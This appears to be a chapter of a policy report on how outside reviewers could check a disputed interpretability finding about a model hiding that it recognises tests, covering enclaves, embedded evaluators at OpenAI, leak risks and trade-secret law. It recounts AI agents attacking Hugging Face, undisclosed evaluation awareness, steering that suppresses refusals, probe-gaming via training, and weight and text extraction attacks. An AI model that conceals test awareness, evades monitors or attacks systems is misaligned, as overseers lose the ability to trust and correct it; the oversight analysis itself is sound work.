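For Mythos Preview, whether an enclave is useful depends on which check the reviewer wants to run. The transcripts behind the 6.5% figure belong to Anthropic, so there is no reason to hide them from it. For that check, an enclave would add only proof of which software and weights ran, and a remote interface with fingerprints would give most of that proof much sooner. An enclave would be more useful for the reviewer's own rewritten scenarios, because Anthropic could train on them if it saw them. Running them needs only text output, which the Gemini pilot has already demonstrated on a closed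 model. However, each scenario would be a long conversation with invented tools and an AI investigator that also has to run inside the enclave.

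## Work on the developer's premises

An enclave suits a reviewer who can write the analysis code in advance, but one who has to see each result before choosing the next check needs a looser arrangement. One such arrangement is to work inside the developer as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access to internal systems. OpenAI began allowing this in its offices in 2026.

Outside assessment used to mean mainly testing a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described it as evaluating frontier models to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final checkpoint misses too much, because some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company uses the model internally, and some depend as much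 on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo also listed evaluation awareness as a limitation. A reviewer of a disputed interpretability finding has a simpler reason to go on site, since the tools, the logs and the people who did the analysis are already there.

### Devices, supervision and staff

METR and Redwood Research worked on site at OpenAI when they reviewed its system for monitoring its AI agents, from July 21 to August 11, 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Both researchers had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

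A reviewer who works on the developer's devices keeps notes, scripts and test prompts on a machine the developer owns, so the developer may be able to see anything the reviewer types. The reviewer may also need permission to install software, including any independent tools they plan to compare with the developer's. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, negotiated the right to use some of its own tools and evaluations at OpenAI.

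The developer also has a say in who comes. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that OpenAI must approve the staff it sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Screening could be a particular problem for interpretability, because few people can judge a verbalizer and many of them work for a competitor. Neel Nanda, who reviewed Anthropic's global workspace paper, works at Google DeepMind, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule might well keep someone like him out of Anthropic's offices.

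Transluce takes disagreements about access first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also approach the committee directly. A reviewer of a disputed finding would need a similar route, because the contact might have produced the finding.

OpenAI was still expanding its monitoring system during the METR and Redwood review, so the researchers assessed it as it stood on and before July 21. A reviewer of an interpretability finding should likewise agree with the developer on fixed versions of the checkpoint, tools and scripts before the visit.

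### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In a separate exercise, OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

They had far more material than three people could read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". If the dispute had been about an interpretability finding, using these agents would have added another unreliable AI judge to those already in question.

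A reviewer of the Mythos Preview figure would have an easier reading task than the Hugging Face investigators, who had to reconstruct what had happened and so couldn't rely on a sample in the same way. The reviewer already knows which number to check, and a random sample is enough for much of the checking. Reading 300 unflagged verbalizer descriptions at one minute each, to see how many cases the grader missed, would take five hours. If the audits contain 46,000 model turns, as the earlier estimate assumed, reading every description at that rate would take about 96 eight-hour days, and three people working for six days have at most 18.

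Records also can't show what a model would have done under other conditions. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, posted on the *Alignment Forum* in August 2026, makes this point by listing experiments its contributors would run with unrestricted access to OpenAI. One was to tell the model that OpenAI's researchers would be closely monitoring its progress, to find out whether it knew that OpenAI did not want the attack. A reviewer could run a similar test on Mythos Preview. Anthropic suppressed a direction for "being monitored" in the model's activations, and the reviewer could add or remove a plain statement about monitoring in the same scenarios. If suppressing the direction and adding the statement changed the model's behaviour in opposite ways, as one would expect, the steering result would be more convincing.

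The investigators also depended on people inside OpenAI. Tomek Korbak was their technical contact there, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. OpenAI has since fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. A reviewer who looks into a finding months later may discover that the person who understood it best has left.

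### The November 2026 agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for his company on September 12. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company offered access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with staff, depending on the assessment.

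Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will look at whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. According to *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report, they will have access to relevant code and datasets and the results of reinforcement-learning runs, with the available reasoning and rewards, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. This access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but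 has agreed not to withhold it because it is unfavourable.

Transluce has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training. It has access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and to their raw reasoning. It can also read selected evaluations, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for the compute and provides devices and workspace. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

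METR's first assessment concerns misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can sample relevant checkpoints and read the run's transcripts and monitoring records. Within those limits, it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. The agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is only preliminary.

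METR had asked for more access in an October proposal for alignment assessments. According to Mother Jones, it wrote that evaluators should ideally have the code and infrastructure access of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment would be "less expansive". METR's standard would also suit a disputed interpretability finding, where it would give the reviewer the same access as the analyst who produced the number.

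As described so far, the work of Apollo, Transluce and METR relies mainly on text, such as prompts, replies, reasoning and records. Only Goodfire's task explicitly involves activations.

### Whether Goodfire could re-run a disputed finding

Goodfire, an interpretability company, says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and many of its staff did early work on sparse autoencoders. Its engineers have collected activations from a trillion-weight open model, so they have dealt with the hook and storage problems that could take up much of another reviewer's short visit.

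Under the agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse model internals. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Goodfire says it will have "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems". Mother Jones calls this the vaguest description of the four, which seems fair.

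Suppose OpenAI reported that in 6.5% of turns one of its models had recognised that it was being tested without saying so, and a critic disputed the figure. Goodfire would probably have the skills and much of the equipment to check it, but its task is to monitor a training run, which means reading checkpoints as they change and finding problems in time to fix them. Re-running the analysis would require the exact checkpoint the analysts used, and nothing in the description of Goodfire's task commits OpenAI to making an old checkpoint available again.

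Goodfire also brings its own platform. A re-run requires the original probe, dictionary or verbalizer, so Goodfire would be doing a rebuild or an independent test if it used its own tools. Either would be valuable, particularly from people who had no part in the original analysis. But a feature's absence from Goodfire's dictionary would be little evidence against the original finding unless OpenAI also shared the original direction.

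Another difficulty is who chooses the questions. METR can set priorities within its agreed run, while OpenAI describes Goodfire's work as a service to OpenAI's researchers. If Goodfire found that a published figure was wrong, its main audience would include the people who published it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

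Debugging could compromise a later check too. If Goodfire finds a feature linked to concealment and OpenAI retrains the model on Goodfire's advice, Goodfire has an interest in concluding that the concealment is gone. One of its methods could also make the check itself less reliable. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes this method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards, in which probes of a model's internals supply the rewards during training. Training then pushes the model towards activations that score well, whether or not its behaviour changes in the intended way. A deception probe used like this would be poor evidence about deception afterwards, because the training could have moved the relevant activations away from the probe's direction. Goodfire may not use the method at OpenAI, but if it does, a reviewer needs to know which probes supplied the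 rewards and should use others for the test.

The two companies may also be too close commercially. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than \$5 billion, about four times the \$1.25 billion valuation at which Goodfire raised money in 2026. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. That counts in favour of its independence, but a critic would be unlikely to choose a reviewer that the developer had recently tried to buy.

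So the published mandate is not enough for a re-run. An additional agreement could fix most of this by naming the disputed finding, freezing the checkpoint, and giving the reviewer the original tools and the choice of controls. Goodfire staff who had not worked on debugging that model could do the check. OpenAI could also give Apollo or Transluce, which have published clearer terms about what they can report, access to activations through Goodfire's platform.

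### The promise of employee-like access

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and several AI safety researchers say the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what evaluators may investigate.

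The evaluators themselves acknowledge that their access is limited. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that such tight limits make the pilot less credible as an embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that the job for OpenAI covers only "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive result.

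OpenAI told NPR in response that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators have access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. The company links the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety controls. Mowshowitz finds this link plausible but points out that Altman's pledge was much stronger.

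The critics are right about the promise, but the terms might still be enough for reviewing a disputed finding. A reviewer of the 6.5% figure doesn't need to see everything an employee sees, but does need complete access to one analysis, including the parts that did not work. The lack of Slack access would still be a problem, because analysts often decide in chat to use a particular threshold or discard a bad run, and the formal documentation may never mention it. Searching the relevant channels for the experiment's name would be a reasonable compromise.

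The reply about standards is only partly convincing. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluators. OpenAI could ask all four organisations to do the same, so that readers could compare their terms.

### The Mythos Preview finding on these terms

If Anthropic invited a reviewer to check the Mythos Preview finding on the terms OpenAI gave its evaluators, no single agreement would be enough, but most parts of the finding have some counterpart in one of the agreements.

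| Part of the finding | Closest term at OpenAI | What the reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Audit transcripts | Transluce reads many transcripts from earlier runs | The complete set, with exclusions and abandoned runs |
| Checkpoint | Apollo and METR can query checkpoints from training | The particular early version, with its hash |
| Activations | Goodfire analyses model internals | The original layer, token and hook |
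| Verbalizer | Apollo gets relevant code | The weights of the snapshot that Anthropic used |
| Grader | Transluce reviews internal evaluations | The exact prompt and the text the grader saw |
| Steering | Goodfire analyses model internals | The original vectors, and freedom to choose controls |
| Interpretation | METR designs its own experiments | Scenarios that Anthropic has not seen |

The recount depends on a complete set of transcripts, so giving the reviewer only selected ones is a serious weakness. If the reviewer could read the storage where the audit software saved its runs, nobody would need to select any.

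The verbalizer could be the hardest item to obtain. It is a modified copy of the model, so under the terms that Apollo accepted, a developer could withhold it on both security and intellectual property grounds. For the recount, though, a reviewer working on site would only need permission to run it on chosen activations and read its output.

The system card leaves open which early version produced the 6.5%, whether a turn shared by a dozen branches counted once or twelve times, and whether the grader saw the whole scenario. An analyst on staff could probably explain all three in an hour. The analyst could also tell the reviewer how many verbalizers Anthropic had trained before choosing this one, which the reviewer couldn't learn from any analysis of the final tool.

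OpenAI's rules would make such interviews less useful. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may question, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches an evaluator, the evaluator has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An analyst who privately doubted the 6.5% might therefore never speak to the reviewer. A reviewer should ask OpenAI to list everyone who worked on the analysis from the start, probably a small group for a single finding.

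Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is tolerable for technical facts because the reviewer can use conversations as leads. If the analyst says that a second verbalizer gave 3%, the reviewer can look for that run in the logs, but the rule causes trouble when the logs no longer exist.

A reviewer could do a well-prepared recount in six days, the length of the visit after the Hugging Face attack. A visit of six weeks, or about 30 working days, like Transluce's, would leave time for most of the other checks. Only a visit as long as Apollo's four months would comfortably allow a reviewer to train a new verbalizer and find out why it disagreed with the old one.

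### Following leads and leaving a record

On-site work is most useful when each check depends on the last. If a rebuilt dictionary lacked the "unsafe and risky code" feature, a reviewer in Anthropic's offices could find the nearest feature, see that it was a poor match, build a probe, and start steering with both directions, all in one day. Inside an enclave, each of those steps could require another round of approval. The reviewer could also use the original experiment's hardware and software, which avoids moving the model to chips that support enclaves and makes a large rebuild possible on the developer's existing clusters.

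The freedom to explore also creates false alarms. If a reviewer runs 40 independent checks and each has a 5% chance of finding a discrepancy by accident, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$$

The reviewer should log every check, including those that found nothing, and repeat any surprising result on new transcripts. The reviewer would ask the same of Anthropic's analysts for the candidate features they tried.

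Unlike an enclave, on-site work gives people who were not there no signed proof of what ran. Readers of the Hugging Face report have to trust three investigators about what they saw, and the investigators had to trust that OpenAI had shown them the right records. A reviewer visiting Anthropic could hash the checkpoint file, but only on a machine that Anthropic controls. Anthropic seems unlikely to swap the file deliberately, since several employees would have to take part or keep quiet. An honest mistake about which early version is in a folder seems much more likely, and the reviewer's hash would expose it only if Anthropic had recorded a hash during the original experiment.

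At the end of each day, a reviewer can hash the day's scripts, outputs and notes together with the previous day's hash, and take only the resulting string out of the building. This takes little effort, and the string reveals nothing about the contents. If anyone later questions the report, the developer can open the stored notes to a second reviewer, who can check them against the string to confirm that nobody has changed them since. This check won't catch mistakes in the original notes.

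For the most important figures, the reviewer could explore on site and then run a final script in an enclave. Both sides would have read the code by then, and the output would be short enough to approve in advance. The recount and the steering experiment suit this plan, although nobody has yet run a model of that size with its verbalizer in an enclave. Training a new verbalizer in one would be much harder, so readers would still have to rely on the reviewer's account of that training.

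## What each kind of access could leak

A reviewer will see things the developer normally keeps private, whether they work in the developer's offices, inside an enclave or over a remote interface. Developers object that this could lead to theft of the weights, reveal the model's design, expose users' conversations or give the wrong person a dangerous version of the model. Evidence supports all four objections, but they don't apply equally to every check of a finding like the 6.5%.

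### Theft of the weights

Giving outsiders access to the weights could let someone steal a model that was expensive to train. RAND's report on securing model weights (2024) cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing that costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the developer can't take the copy back.

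Each outside reviewer is another person a spy could recruit. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from phishing to an armed break-in. Several work through people, and recruiters rarely admit who they are. Many safety reviewers want AI companies to be more open or AI progress to slow, and RAND warns that a spy can invent a cause like these to suit the target.

The reviewer's employer is also a target. Tlaie and Farrell ranked threats to remote evaluations by the skill and intent they require. The threats range from accidentally posting an access key in public, which requires neither, to a state breaking into the evaluator's systems to steal the weights.

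RAND defined five security levels. A developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal groups and its own disgruntled employees. One at level 5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which RAND judged "currently not possible" in 2024. In a May 2025 report on what it calls its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic described limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for sensitive actions and control over the software on staff devices, all aimed at non-state attackers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever competitors do.

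These are the company's own accounts, and a LessWrong post, *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, disputes that the company meets the standard. The policy text quoted in the post covers theft by employees but excludes sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. The ASL-3 commitment therefore doesn't cover a reviewer recruited by a foreign state, but it doesn't cover a recruited employee either.

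How much reviewers increase the risk of a leak, in percentage terms, depends on how many people already have access. If each person has the same small chance of leaking the weights, the total risk grows roughly in proportion to their number. Three reviewers with the same access as staff would then raise it by about 1.5% if 200 people already have access, and by about 15% if 20 do. The objection to reviewers is therefore strongest at the developers that have restricted access most. RAND's experts disagreed strongly over whether developers must cut the number of people with access to the low tens.

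A reviewer doesn't need the same access as people who can read the model's weights freely. RAND notes that most work with a model doesn't require such access. At RAND's security level 3, even authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder. A reviewer who uses the same software creates no new copy to steal.

Interpretability makes this harder, because RAND recommends that that software offer only simple operations and include as little outside code as possible. A hook runs in the same process as the model, so a malicious one could read weights as easily as activations. The developer should install one hook that it has checked and let the reviewer choose the layer, token and steering vector. A reviewer who wants to train a new verbalizer needs to run much more code, and the developer has to inspect that code or restrict what can leave the machine.

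### What outputs reveal

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and still give part of them away through the model's answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed this on commercial models. At its last step, a language model multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$ to give a score $s$ to every token in its vocabulary:

$$s = W h$$

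The activation is much shorter than the list of scores, so the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the activation has numbers. Someone who sees enough scores can count those ways to find the model's width, and can also recover $W$, apart from an unknown transformation.

Carlini and colleagues recovered this entire last layer from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under \$20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also measured the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, for about \$200 and \$800, and OpenAI confirmed both widths. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost \$2,000 for one version and \$8,000 for the other, but did not extract it.

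OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack was about ten times cheaper when users could both see token probabilities and adjust the scores of chosen tokens, so one proposed defence was to forbid using the two together.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 744-billion-weight stand-in, it would hold about 819 million weights, or 0.11% of the total, given a width of 8,192 and an assumed vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

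Deeper access could make extraction easier. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients might let an evaluator recover internal parameters "or even weights". The studies they cite are much narrower. According to Carlini and colleagues, one used gradients to copy a two-layer network, and another recovered the final layer of a model whose other layers were already public. Nobody has shown anything similar for a frontier model, though a developer can reasonably worry about unpublished attacks.

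A rival can also imitate a model without extracting any weights. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes spending under \$300 to copy commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The outputs used for training cost about \$88 from OpenAI and \$68 from Cohere. An embedding resembles an activation, so this is some evidence that a large set of activations would help an imitator. But an embedding model does one narrow job, and imitating a frontier chat model would take far more data.

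A reviewer of the Mythos Preview finding needs very few scores. To test how well an open model substitutes for a closed one, as Chlenski and colleagues did, a reviewer needs only the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers. The developer can return that number and refuse requests to adjust scores. It should be especially reluctant to give the same person both full scores and last-layer activations, because together they would reveal $W$ exactly.

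The width is harder to hide, since anyone who receives a raw activation can count its entries. A reviewer who supplies a steering vector also has to know the width. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths, and they agreed. A developer could ask a reviewer for the same promise.

### Text recovered from activations

Someone may be able to reconstruct the original text from saved activations, even though the activations look like meaningless numbers. A developer that shares activations from its customers' conversations could therefore be revealing the conversations themselves.

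In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models give different activations for different input texts, even though some components of these models can map different inputs to the same output. They ran billions of tests on six models and found no two texts with the same activations. Their algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructs the exact input from the activations in time proportional to the input's length.

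*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the proof, so each full set of its last-layer activations, one per token, comes from exactly one text. The remaining difficulty is finding that text efficiently.

Recovering the input from a model's output scores is much harder. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens from models with 33 million to 3 billion weights. The length of the input and the size of the vocabulary mattered more than the number of weights, so a frontier model's size may give its users little protection.

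These results don't mean that every saved activation contains a whole conversation. The Mythos Preview count uses one activation per turn. In the stand-in, that is 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits. A single activation can therefore distinguish between arbitrary texts of at most

$$\frac{8{,}192 \times 16}{16.6} \approx 7{,}900 \text{ tokens}$$

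Real text is more predictable than arbitrary text, so the true limit is higher. Even so, an activation near the end of a very long conversation may not contain enough information to reconstruct the conversation word for word. It could still reveal a short message or the topic of a long one, and a topic is the kind of thing a verbalizer describes.

Probe scores reveal less, but a reviewer who can score the same token along 8,192 independent directions can work out the whole activation. Someone who can run the model might even be able to use one 16-bit score per token to test guesses about the text, although none of these studies tried this. For private text, an interface should limit the number of directions per token and return one verdict per turn.

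Developers should apply the same consent, access rules and deletion dates to saved activations as to the conversations themselves. If a developer deletes a transcript but keeps the activations, it may still be able to recover the conversation. For the same reason, a developer that promises to delete a reviewer's hidden prompts should also delete the activations from those prompts.

This objection is weak against a recount of the 6.5%, because AI investigators wrote the user's side of the audit conversations. It matters for a control made of real high-stakes conversations, for which the developer would release only counts.

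Even a count could reveal something about one person, and Tlaie and Farrell suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results. If one person's conversations can change the count by at most $\Delta$, the typical size of the noise is

$$\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. With at most 20 turns per person and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise is about 20 turns. In a sample of 46,000 turns, that moves the rate by only 0.04 percentage points. In a sample of 2,700 turns, the size of Anthropic's coding control, it moves the rate by 0.7 points, more than twice the 0.3% that Anthropic reported. A private control therefore has to be large.

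### Model variants with weaker safeguards

For some models, the most dangerous thing a reviewer could leak is the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model or study its classifiers might also learn how to get around the safeguards on the public version. Anthropic initially limited even the ordinary Mythos Preview to selected partners, so it has a strong reason to be careful with an unfiltered copy.

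Withholding the helpful-only model does not remove the risk, because steering can also weaken a model's safeguards. In Anthropic's own steering experiment, for example, the steered model cooperated more with misuse. A reviewer who can steer with any vector might find one that suppresses refusals, and fine-tuning could have the same effect. Developers should treat access to either unrestricted steering or fine-tuning as access to a less guarded model.

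To limit the risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest methods that other industries use with auditors, such as accounts that expire automatically, access to only what the job requires, separation of duties between people, and logs of who did what. On site, a developer can add staff screening, escorts and dedicated rooms for reading documents. These precautions are sensible, but Charnock and colleagues offer no evidence of how well they work for AI models, and a reviewer who has seen a dangerous answer may still remember it.

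Avoiding dangerous answers in the first place is safer. In a recount of the 6.5%, the model only processes saved transcripts and generates no new text, so the reviewer can work with the classifiers off at little risk. The steering experiment produces new replies, but only to a fixed list of scenarios. The developer can keep those replies on site and redact them like other hazardous transcripts.

The reviewer's own scenarios carry more risk, because the developer may not know in advance what they will elicit. The classifiers could be left running but only raise alarms, without changing the model's replies. If an alarm goes off, the session could pause until one person from each side has looked at the flagged exchange. For hidden prompts, the developer's person would have to see that exchange, and the reviewer would have to accept that the prompt is no longer hidden.

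### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data can hinder theft of a frontier model's weights because the weights are very large, while most legitimate output is small. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that Anthropic restricts outbound traffic to prevent anyone from stealing the full weights. In a statement quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects such passages, Anthropic said it expected the limits to become low enough that a thief who had broken into its systems would still struggle to copy the weights before being detected.

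For a file of size $S$ and a cap of $r$ per day, the transfer takes $S/r$ days. A cap of 1 GB a day would be generous for text, since a server writing 1,000 tokens a second produces only about 0.35 GB a day. Under that cap, the materials in a review would take very different times to leave:

| Material | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer descriptions for the 6.5% recount | 0.04 GB | About an hour |
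| One probe score for every token in the audits | 0.23 GB | Under six hours |
| Activations for the 6.5% recount | 0.75 GB | 18 hours |
| A new dictionary with a million features | 33 GB | 33 days |
| The stand-in's weights at 8 bits | 744 GB | About two years |
| A trillion-weight model at 8 bits | 1 TB | Nearly three years |
| Activations for a billion tokens at one layer | 16.4 TB | 45 years |
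| Activations for training a new dictionary | 131 TB | About 360 years |

The activations for a billion tokens take up 16 times as much space as the trillion-weight model. Any cap on outgoing data low enough to stop someone taking the weights will also stop a reviewer taking those activations. If the developer raised the cap enough for the reviewer to copy the activations within a month, a thief could copy the weights in under two days. The reviewer therefore has to train the dictionary where the model runs, on the developer's machines or in an enclave, and take out only the results.

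RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. For an interpretability review, the developer can avoid much of the damage by providing computers and storage beside the model. If it provides only a capped remote connection, a reviewer can do a recount but not a large rebuild.

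A daily cap is not enough by itself, because a thief could copy a little each day. During a four-month visit like Apollo's, 1 GB a day adds up to about 120 GB, or 16% of the stand-in's weights. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would halve the model's size and double that share. A total limit of 5 GB for the whole review would leave room for the recount's results and amount to less than 1% of the weights. All accounts should share that limit, so that opening more doesn't raise it.

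Network caps also don't stop someone from carrying data out on a hard drive. At level 4, RAND bans devices near the weights and calls for hardware to enforce the output limit, so that an attacker who takes over the software can't remove it. Company devices that stay in the building, as at OpenAI, partly address the risk of data being carried out.

A cap also does not stop small but valuable information from leaking. A dangerous set of instructions might be only a few kilobytes. The steering experiment's 8,000 conversations, at 20,000 tokens each, would come to about 0.64 GB of text, which a rival could use to train an imitation. The developer needs a separate rule for transcripts, such as letting reviewers read them on site and take out only agreed excerpts. No cap covers what people remember, and a later RAND report on algorithmic insights judged such knowledge harder to protect than weights.

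### Access, leaks and safeguards

The safeguards in this table assume that the reviewer works on the developer's machines or in an enclave. The enclave's own weaknesses would add to the remaining risks.

| Access | What could leak | Safeguard | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling with classifiers on | Text for training an imitation | Limits on queries; transcripts stay on site | Slow imitation, as with any paying customer |
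| Token probabilities or full scores | Width and the last layer | Return only the differences needed; no adjusting of scores | Unpublished attacks |
| Probe scores and verbalizer descriptions | Topics, and perhaps wording, of private text | Few directions per token; one verdict per turn; noise on counts | Partial reconstruction by someone who can run the model |
| Raw activations | Input text; width; data for an imitation | Analysis beside the model; a total export limit; deletion along with the transcripts | A reviewer who sees private text during the analysis |
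| Steering | Harmful replies from a model with weakened refusals | Fixed scenarios; replies stay on site; alarms and logs | A reviewer who remembers a dangerous answer |
| Fine-tuning or custom training | Harmful replies; weights, if the training code is malicious | Code review; training beside the model; a total export limit | Malicious code that passes review |
| Classifiers off or a helpful-only model | Help with an attack; ways around public safeguards | Expiring accounts; least privilege; two-person checks on alarms | Misuse by a trusted person |
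| The original verbalizer | A modified copy of the whole model | The developer runs it and returns descriptions | The same as for descriptions |
| A copy of the weights | The whole model, permanently | None that fully works once the copy has left | Theft from the reviewer's systems |

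## Trade secrets and the right to publish

Even a reviewer who copies nothing and leaves every device on site can give away secrets in a report. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with their evaluators over who decides what goes into these reports. The companies base their case on trade secrets. Trade-secret law covers a good deal of what a reviewer would see, but much less of what the reviewer needs to publish.

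### What the law protects

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets nearly the same test. Both laws allow competitors to discover the information independently, and they generally allow people to learn it by taking apart a product they bought.

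A model's architecture usually qualifies as a trade secret. Its width is borderline because Carlini and colleagues measured the width of OpenAI models cheaply through the company's public service. A competitor could argue that this makes the width readily ascertainable, and OpenAI could respond that its terms of use forbid reverse engineering.

Training methods have the strongest claim to trade secret protection. The rules that scored Mythos Preview's reasoning text during training, for example, might save a rival months of trial and error. Training data can qualify as a collection even if every document in it is public, because selecting and mixing the documents takes money and skill. Failed experiments can qualify too, since a competitor saves money by knowing what doesn't work. This could make it harder for a reviewer to report how many verbalizers Anthropic trained before it chose the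 one that gave 6.5%.

Whether an interpretability tool is a trade secret depends on the tool. Anthropic has published its method for training verbalizers and released code for open models, so the general method is not secret. The trained verbalizer for Mythos Preview almost certainly is a trade secret, because it is a modified copy of the model. The case is weaker for a probe or steering direction, which is a list of numbers that does nothing without the weights. Anthropic might still want to withhold a direction that suppresses refusals, but for security reasons.

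The details a reviewer most needs to publish are hardly trade secrets. A rival probably couldn't make money from the grader's prompt, the rule for excluding audits, or the decision to count a shared turn once or twelve times. Anthropic keeps its audit scenarios private mainly so that future models won't train on them. The 6.5% figure is already public, so a corrected one would reveal little more.

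Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety evidence private: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive, like compute or training information. A developer that redacts a passage should say which reason applies. Readers can then ask whether the passage could plausibly help an attacker, or whether a competitor would still care about it a year later.

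### Showing a secret and publishing it

A trade secret survives disclosure to someone who has promised to keep it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned research data that a pesticide maker had to submit to a government agency. The US Supreme Court treated the data as property and explained that an owner loses the property right by disclosing a secret to people who have no duty to protect it. Companies therefore routinely show secrets to suppliers and contractors under non-disclosure agreements.

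Anthropic could show its verbalizer to a reviewer bound to confidentiality without giving up legal protection. The remaining practical risk is that the reviewer breaks the promise, since a lawsuit can't make published information secret again. Publishing the verbalizer, by contrast, would end its secrecy for everyone.

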